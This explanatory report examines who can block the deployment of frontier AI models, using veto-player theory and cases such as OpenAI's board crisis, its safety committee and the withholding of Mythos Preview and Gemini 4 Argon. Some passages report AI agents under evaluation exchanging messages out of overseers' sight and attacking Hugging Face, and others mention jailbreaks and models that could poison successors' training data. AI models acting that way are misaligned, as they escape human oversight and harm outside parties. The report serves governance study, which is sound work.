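# Who can block the deployment of a frontier AI model

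## What counts as a veto over an AI deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models and then deploy them, meaning they make them available inside the company, to selected customers or to everyone. A deployment needs the cooperation of many parties. The developer's managers have to approve it and engineers have to carry it out. A data centre operator has to run the model on chips that a supplier agreed to sell, and governments have to permit the service or at least not interfere with it.

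Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that companies, investors and countries have arranged matters so that nobody in this chain is in a position to say no. That claim can be checked against ten cases, most from 2023 to 2026, which concern refusals by a developer's board and managers, its staff, cloud hosts, chip suppliers, regulators, legislatures, courts and customers.

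### From the end of training to use

Training gives the developer a file of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer's own staff are usually the first to use the model. This internal deployment can come before a release or replace it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the developer's core infrastructure. A misaligned or compromised model doing these tasks could skew safety research, leave exploitable holes in code or poison its successor's training data before any customer has seen the model.

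The law covers internal deployment mostly through reporting requirements. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a description of how the developer uses the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither text specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. Receiving a quarterly summary also doesn't give an official a veto, because the developer doesn't need the official's consent.

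That leaves people inside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to deploy as part of risk evaluation, in which a developer compares the risks it has found with criteria it set beforehand. Many developers publish such criteria in a safety framework, a policy on which risks would make them hold back or restrict a model. A framework can describe the procedure without naming who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 per cent for its account of its governance. The developer had described three stages (plan, evaluate and mitigate, decide) and promised to involve senior decision-makers, but gave too little detail on which bodies those were.

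The next stage is often a limited release, in which only named customers or testers get access. The customers have to sign a contract, and if the model runs on another company's servers, that company has to agree to host it. Some testers are government bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. British and American government testers have found jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. A tester can therefore change a release without having the power to refuse it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an outsider can ask, warn or publish at most laboratories but cannot stop anything.

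General release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms. Hosts matter more at this stage because the service needs far more computing power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a cloud provider can respond to a customer that breaks the rules by suspending the account, rationing the specialised chips or declining to deploy the model. Providers already do such things in their ordinary business. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, however, and its developer cannot recall them, so the developer's refusal has little effect after publication.

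The last step is use in a particular setting, where the deploying organisation also has decisions to make. In a hospital, a bank or an army, this may be a high-stakes deployment, one whose failure or misuse could cause severe harm. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deploying organisation must assign those people, monitor the system and keep the logs. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares such rules in five jurisdictions and favours a layered arrangement, in which developers decide whether to release a dangerous capability and the organisation that bears the consequences has the final say over each action. This works well for a bank approving a payment, but less well where the deploying organisation's intended use is itself the danger, because the people who would be harmed may not be party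 to the contract.

### Veto points and veto players

Political scientists have studied this kind of chain for decades, mainly in legislatures. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why doctors had blocked national health insurance in Switzerland but not in Sweden, although leading private practitioners opposed it in both countries. Immergut argued that a group's influence depends more on its access to veto points, the places in the legislative process where opponents can block a bill or win concessions, than on its size or money. A Swedish government with a secure majority could count on parliament to pass its bills. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no such majority, so doctors with friends in parliament could win concessions there. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum. The strength of the profession did not explain the difference,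 since Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were scarcer (one for every 1,120 inhabitants in 1959, against one for 710 in Switzerland) and more than 90 per cent of them belonged to a single association.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, either because the constitution requires it (the US president, House and Senate) or because a governing coalition would break up without that agreement. Large changes are harder when there are more veto players or their views are further apart. Tsebelis also described agenda setters, the players who make take-it-or-leave-it proposals to the others. In an AI deployment, the developer is usually the agenda setter, since it picks the model, the date and the safeguards, and everyone else responds.

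In AI deployment, a veto point is a step at which the deployment stops if a particular party refuses, and that party is the veto holder. The analogy with legislation is loose. A bill that fails in the Senate is dead, at least for the time being, whereas a developer can look for another host if a cloud company declines to host its model. Such companies resemble the gatekeepers of legal theory. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term for private parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and examines when the law should hold them liable for failing to do so. Most AI deployments are lawful, so only the idea of blocking an activity by withholding cooperation applies here.

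A party that can only withhold its consent has much less power once a model is released. In Tsebelis's theory, a refusal normally preserves the status quo, which favours the refusing party only until the release. After that, the running service is the status quo, and an opponent needs somebody to switch it off.

Ganghof (2003) warned in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that a scholar who is flexible enough about who the players are and what they want can nearly always build a veto explanation after the event. One study of British pension reform, for example, accounted for the government's concessions by splitting the executive into separate players. The same risk arises when a developer postpones a model. Without evidence of who refused and what the developer would otherwise have done, the safety team, a regulator or a shortage of chips could each explain the delay.

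Counting formal vetoes also does little to predict whether a policy will be blocked. *Veto Points Revisited* compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary. Slovakia's government pushed through radical reforms between 2002 and 2004, although its opposition had more chances to block them than Hungary's did. Hungary's government tried between 2006 and 2008 and failed, even though its opposition had very few such chances.

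### Formal and effective vetoes

A formal veto is a power to block a deployment under a law, charter or contract. An effective veto is one that works when used, whether or not it is written down. A party can have either without the other. A board may have the right to stop a release but never learn enough to use it, while a few engineers without that right may stop one by refusing to work, because nobody else can do their jobs.

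Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave an economic account of how the two come apart. A principal (a board, say) holds the right to decide, and an agent (the managers) proposes projects. The principal learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The principal's best project is worth B to her, and she expects the agent's favourite to be worth a fraction α of that. Before the cost of finding out, her expected gain is

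E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The second term covers cases where the principal approves what the agent suggests because she does not know enough to do better. If, for illustration, the board can judge 20 per cent of releases for itself and the managers understand 90 per cent of them, the board's choice prevails in 20 per cent of cases and the managers' choice in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Overload and urgency both shift power towards the agent.

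The result depends on the assumption that the principal gains on average from approving the agent's favourite project, which may not hold for frontier models. If a wrong approval could cause severe harm, an uninformed board has a good reason to refuse. Whether boards act on that reason has to be checked against the cases.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define control as the ability of identifiable people or institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the result. Those people or institutions must also answer for it if they fail to act. A clause in a charter is not enough by itself, and neither is an off switch, because someone must also have the standing to order its use. A stop that nobody has ever used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". Their example from banking is the Swiss supervisor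 FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them over the years, but never the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The number of releases a company stops is a poor measure of control, because a high count may reflect either vigilant reviewers or careless engineers who keep submitting bad releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that the count should not be treated as a score. They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. In place of real use of the veto, they also accept a test under independent observation, or a plain admission that neither has happened.

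This answers most of the objection, but a problem familiar from Tsebelis remains. An agenda setter who expects a refusal will not make the proposal, so a very strong veto may leave hardly any trace, even in a register of challenged decisions. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### Four outcomes and five tests

Attempts to stop a deployment end in one of four ways. In a lasting block, the deployment does not happen, or ends, and nothing equivalent replaces it. In a delay, it goes ahead later in much the same form. In a condition, it goes ahead in a changed form, with fewer users, stronger safeguards or some uses off limits. In a failed attempt, it goes ahead anyway because somebody overrides the refusal or bypasses it, for example by turning to another supplier, another country or a new board. These categories can overlap, since a delay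 often produces a condition, and a block counts as lasting only in the sense that it has lasted so far.

Five tests help explain why attempts to block a deployment end differently: authority, information, independence, cost and bypass. The first three come from the definition of control above. Cost and bypass matter because so many of the parties can refuse only their own part in the deployment.

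- Authority to stop. Advising against a release, or asking for more time, does not count. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, find the gap in military AI research: universities could refuse at several identifiable moments, when they accept a grant, license a result or sign a partnership, but they leave the choice to individual researchers.
- Information in time. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation. They did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. These were insiders with full access, and a regulator or a customer would normally know less and learn it later.
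- Independence from those who want to proceed. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can dismiss the person with the stop and who pays that person. Political science has a version of this test. Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, explains that when one party controls the US presidency, House and Senate, analysts treat the three vetoes as "absorbed" and expect none of them to block the others. A board whose members all want the release is in the same position.
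- Ability to bear the cost of refusing. Sahoo and colleagues argue that institutions which hold back pay for it while less scrupulous competitors gain. Their support is a toy model with coefficients they chose themselves, so it illustrates the mechanism without measuring it. Rules can lower the cost. At Toyota any worker may pull a cord that stops the production line, and nobody may punish them for it.
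- Absence of a bypass. Customers of a cloud company can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats machines on a customer's own premises as wholly beyond the cloud company's reach. A developer that has accepted an outside supervisor by contract could withdraw from it, restructure or shift the work abroad.

Cost and bypass are connected. The rival that takes over the refused business supplies the way round, and its profit is the refuser's loss.

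### One model, three clouds

Suppose a developer sells a model through three cloud companies, including Alder and Birch. A security firm runs it on Birch to identify individuals in street video. Birch's terms forbid this, and Birch closes the account when a newspaper reports the work eight months after it began. Birch had the authority to do this and could easily afford to lose one customer, but it found out late. The firm moves to Alder in three weeks and carries on. Birch's refusal ended its own involvement, which may be all it wanted, but did not stop the surveillance.

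Suppose each of three cloud companies has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the firm needed all three, as an American bill needs the House, the Senate and (usually) the president, the chance of a block would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But the firm needs only one, so deployment is blocked only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or just under 3 per cent. Real companies do not decide independently, because they read the same news and answer to some of the same governments. A single government order binding all three would rule them all out at once.

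Practical details can also change the result. If the firm's video archive is on Birch's servers and takes nine months to move, Birch has an effective veto for nine months. If the developer's own terms forbid the use and the developer enforces them, the firm loses access through all three clouds at once. If the developer has already published the weights, the firm can buy machines and run the model itself, and only an authority with power over the firm can stop it.

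## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the committee that can now halt its releases

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control of the whole organisation. They could dismiss the chief executive, and this power let them overrule the managers on a release.

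OpenAI's investors had less say than investors in most startups, who usually get board seats, which give them influence over who runs the company (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and could veto some transactions, but it had no majority on the board, according to court testimony (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, testified that OpenAI had built this structure to resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

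### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors made the decision: Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, who lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Two days later Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced her.

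According to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite, by 18 November pressure from investors and employees had led the directors to seek Altman's return. Altman and Brockman came back on 22 November under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo remained from the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman later rejoined the board.

The board's dispute with Altman was over candour and control of the company, and the directors did not vote on a model. Former directors testified that they removed him over his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said the decision rested on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI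 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). One source cited by Fan and Nguyen, however, saw a deeper split between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, and Sutskever's allies, who favoured the nonprofit mission.

The episode still bears on the power to block a release because, if managers ignore a board's refusal, the directors' last resort is to replace them. OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week.

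### What the directors knew about releases

Much of the public evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which a federal jury heard in Oakland in 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal.

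OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Lopatto 2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, also testified that the company had not told the board beforehand, according to California Insider. Zilis is Musk's companion, so her testimony alone might carry little weight in his lawsuit, but Toner had no such tie to him and gave a consistent account.

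More than 100 million people signed up for ChatGPT within two months. The directors could still have ordered the managers to withdraw it, but they had lost the chance to block its release before anyone depended on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had the right to decide but lacked the managers' information.

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before use. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated the model. She did not think GPT-4 posed a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need people to follow its safety procedures reliably once models became more powerful. If her account is right, Microsoft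 could bypass the board's formal veto by deploying a model without its approval.

The evidence about a third model, GPT-4 Turbo, is weaker. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, and that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. But Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed the lawyers' account was true.

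Sutskever had made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors before the dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that Murati had told him about it and that he had not checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Most or all of the memo's screenshots also came from Murati. He said he hadn't sent the memo to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away.

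The directors were trying to oversee a chief executive, Altman, whom they did not trust, and one of their main documents relied largely on information from one of his colleagues. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A more thorough inquiry would have taken longer and might have alerted Altman, which the directors were trying to avoid.

### The staff letter and Microsoft's offer

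On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came. The signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety. They included Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. Most of OpenAI's managers and employees were on the same side, unlike in staff protests over military contracts, such as the one at Google over Project Maven, where employees opposed their managers.

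Reports had meanwhile reached McCauley and other directors that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he made his offer because he wanted to prevent OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment, California Insider reported.

Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer has some logic, because a nonprofit whose purpose is to make AGI go well might do better to close than to build it badly. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think November 2023 was such a case.

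Microsoft's offer was the weakness in Toner's position. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for AGI itself. With most of the staff as well, Microsoft could probably have continued much of the work. The directors would still have had lawful control of OpenAI, but it would have had few employees, and the models would have come from a company they had no power over. On the five tests, the directors had strong authority and enough independence to use it, but holding out would have meant losing nearly the whole company, and a bypass was ready.

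Campbell testified that the replacement directors worried her because they lacked the safety experience of those who had left.

### From an advisory panel to a formal veto

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after it dissolved a team working on long-term safety. Altman led the committee, and its job was to make recommendations, according to Fortune (2024). It therefore had no authority of its own to stop a release.

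That changed in September 2024, when a 90-day review by the committee led OpenAI to make it an oversight committee of the board. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. The Verge's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* quotes OpenAI as saying the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

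At this point the committee's powers rested on a board resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published and which a later board could have rewritten. Two state attorneys general were able to make it harder to change because OpenAI needed them not to object to a reorganisation.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and to limit the nonprofit to charity in areas such as health and education. The nonprofit would have lost control of the models. State attorneys general supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of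 humanity". After Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new corporation. Both officials dropped their objections in late October 2025 in return for a list of commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can order safeguards, including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model stays within the risk limits that would normally allow its release under OpenAI's own safety framework. Managers therefore cannot answer an objection just by pointing to the model's score, and the committee can refuse a model because of a risk that the framework's tests do not measure.

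Another term limits what directors on the committee and the corporation's board may consider. On safety and security, they may weigh only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anything else. A director who approved a doubtful model because a rival was about to launch one would be in breach, though proving it would require evidence of the motive.

The rules on appointments are less strict. The committee's members come from the nonprofit's board, which alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Kolter cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. As of September 2026, the nonprofit's other nine directors all sat on the corporation's board. This is close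 to what political scientists call an absorbed veto, because most of the people who are supposed to check the company also sit on its board.

Some of them also have commercial ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the corporation after the reorganisation, worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners who fought the original plan, worries that the offer of extra shares rewards speed and could affect the committee's judgement. The committee's duty to consider only the mission forbids members from acting on that incentive but does not remove it.

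Enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. Executives must meet California's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members would be failing in their duties to the charity. But the memorandum does not let either official halt a release directly, and they might not learn of a decision until the model was in use. The memorandum requires only advance notice to California for material changes to the committee's authority. The nonprofit has promised that the power to halt releases will continue, so a court might have to decide how much of the committee's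 other authority the board can take away.

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has an outside body that helps choose its directors but does not vote on model releases. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, consists of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose some of its directors and in time a majority, as the company described it in 2023. They could replace directors who approved a reckless release, but probably too late to stop it. Kolter's committee can refuse a particular model, but most of its members are directors of the company that wants to sell it, a conflict from which the trustees are better protected. The Trust is less protected from investors than the committee is, because a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent, whereas OpenAI needs California's agreement to end its memorandum.

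### How the committee has used its power

Days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

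He was more forthcoming under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026, where he testified that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for more data before its final review, which delayed the model in practice, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a September review of OpenAI's commitments and rated the company compliant on the power to halt releases.

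Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's veto is more than formal, and it partly supplies the record of changed decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or whether they changed in the meantime. The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Kolter described requests for delay, but nothing in his testimony shows the committee refusing a model that managers were determined to release.

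The rest of the review is more critical. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the corporation, and the committee's members are all part-time. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, but they appear to work for the corporation whose models the committee reviews. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The reviewers also noted that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreements required it to do by late October 2026. The two directors appointed in July joined both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

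Some of these criticisms rest on what OpenAI has not disclosed. The contract that defines the committee's approval right is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the right is or what counts as a safety and security decision. The committee may also have help that OpenAI has not announced. But a part-time committee that depends on managers' briefings has the same difficulty as the 2023 board, even if its legal powers are clearer.

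The most serious test came in the summer of 2026, before any release was at issue. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public.

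OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were still inside the company. But the committee's remit also covers the processes for developing models, so it could arguably have demanded a stop to the evaluations if it had known about them. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a sign that the corporation may be breaching its duty to put the mission first. That is possible, though poor monitoring and a misjudged warning could explain the events without a profit motive.

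In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in a forthcoming model called Astra, and it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 September, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

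The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the September decision to those researchers and does not mention the committee. Kolter and his colleagues may have asked for the delay privately, or managers may have expected them to object and acted first. The managers also had their own reasons to delay, since Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

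## Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon: models their developers held back

A developer's managers can stop a release more easily than anyone else, as OpenAI's managers did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. They see the test results first, and nobody else can launch the model. But they aren't independent, because they are also responsible for the revenue a launch would bring in. Safety frameworks partly address this by having managers commit to conditions for refusing a release before there is a finished model and a launch date.

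### How a safety framework leads to a refusal

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the usual steps, starting with defining "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for hacking if it helps attackers enough to cause severe harm beyond what would be expected in a world without generative AI. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it comes to each level. They also set alert thresholds to warn them if a model might reach a level before the next full assessment.

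If a model has reached a level, staff add safeguards, such as monitoring or checks on users' identities, and try to bypass them. They then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" agrees. Google does not name this body or quantify acceptable risk, and it concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The same body can let a small group of trusted testers use a model without the full assessment.

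Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of their decisions afterwards. Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research.

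None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework concerns hacking, although hacking was the company's reason for holding back Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's published list of changes since then does not include the removal of a hacking threshold. Its managers therefore seem to have refused a general release without any rule in the framework requiring them to.

### What the frameworks allow if rivals go ahead

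Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the Mythos announcement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy dropped the commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing safeguards. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

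The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has that lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their safeguards before going ahead.

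If Anthropic and two rivals reached this level in the same month, and one of the rivals had weak safeguards, neither commitment would apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its managers. However, if the risk from rivals' models plays a major part in the case for going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report. This gives the trustees a veto they do not normally have, although the report may cover several models.

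Google's clause allows it to consider, when judging whether a model is safe enough to release, whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google's release would probably add little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but it weakens the veto over a series of releases, because each careless launch makes the next company's launch easier to justify.

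### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a misconfigured content system exposed a draft blog post about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce the model. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a group of technology and security firms. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried Mythos would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

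The model's system card, a 244-page account of its abilities and risks, described it as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos scored so well on capture-the-flag benchmarks, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find, that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Without human help, it could also find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

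Anthropic said that, outside the tests, the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most of this evidence came from the company, but Just Security reported that Britain's AI Security Institute made its own assessment and found a "step up" over other frontier models in cyber capability.

Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing the model, had 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself. The others were Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz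 (2026). It also told the US government about the model, according to the New York Law Journal.

The plan was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Finding a flaw protects no one until someone writes a fix and users install it, so anyone judging by the count alone would overestimate how much safer the software had become.

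About two months after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for public use. The US government, which also objected to wider access to Mythos, soon forced the company to take Fable 5 offline for a time. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to a different Claude model, while Mythos is more permissive and only available to vetted organisations.

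Anthropic thus delayed public access to most of the model's abilities by about two months and has kept the most dangerous ones restricted for much longer. Its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2* still says access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google held its model back for a much shorter time. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public "for now" to prevent hackers from misusing it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Outside Google, only members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders could use the model. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that the programme had opened on 3 September and had more than 650 member organisations.

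Google said it was still adjusting Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards in response to early testers and strengthening them against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fairwind members got a version without the cyber safeguards. Google also said Argon could find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). One flaw it found, which earlier frontier models had missed, was in healthcare software that hospitals around the world use.

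Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, signed the announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but this doesn't establish who made the decision, because the framework leaves it to the unnamed governance function. Google voluntarily gave the US government early access, and Hürriyet Daily News mentions no official request to hold the model back. Google may still have considered the government's views. The day before, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was at the White House with other technology executives to sign a voluntary accord on policing the risks of their own systems.

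The hold lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumer access was limited to subscribers to Google's paid Pro and Ultra plans (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*).

Anthropic had publicly released Claude Opus 5.5, a model of similar general strength, the week before Google's announcement. In Google's comparison, Opus 5.5 scored 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, and Argon scored 77.9 per cent. Holding Argon back therefore did little to keep coding ability of this level from the public. But Google was concerned about hacking, and these scores do not show whether Opus 5.5, with its safeguards on, would have helped an attacker as much as Argon.

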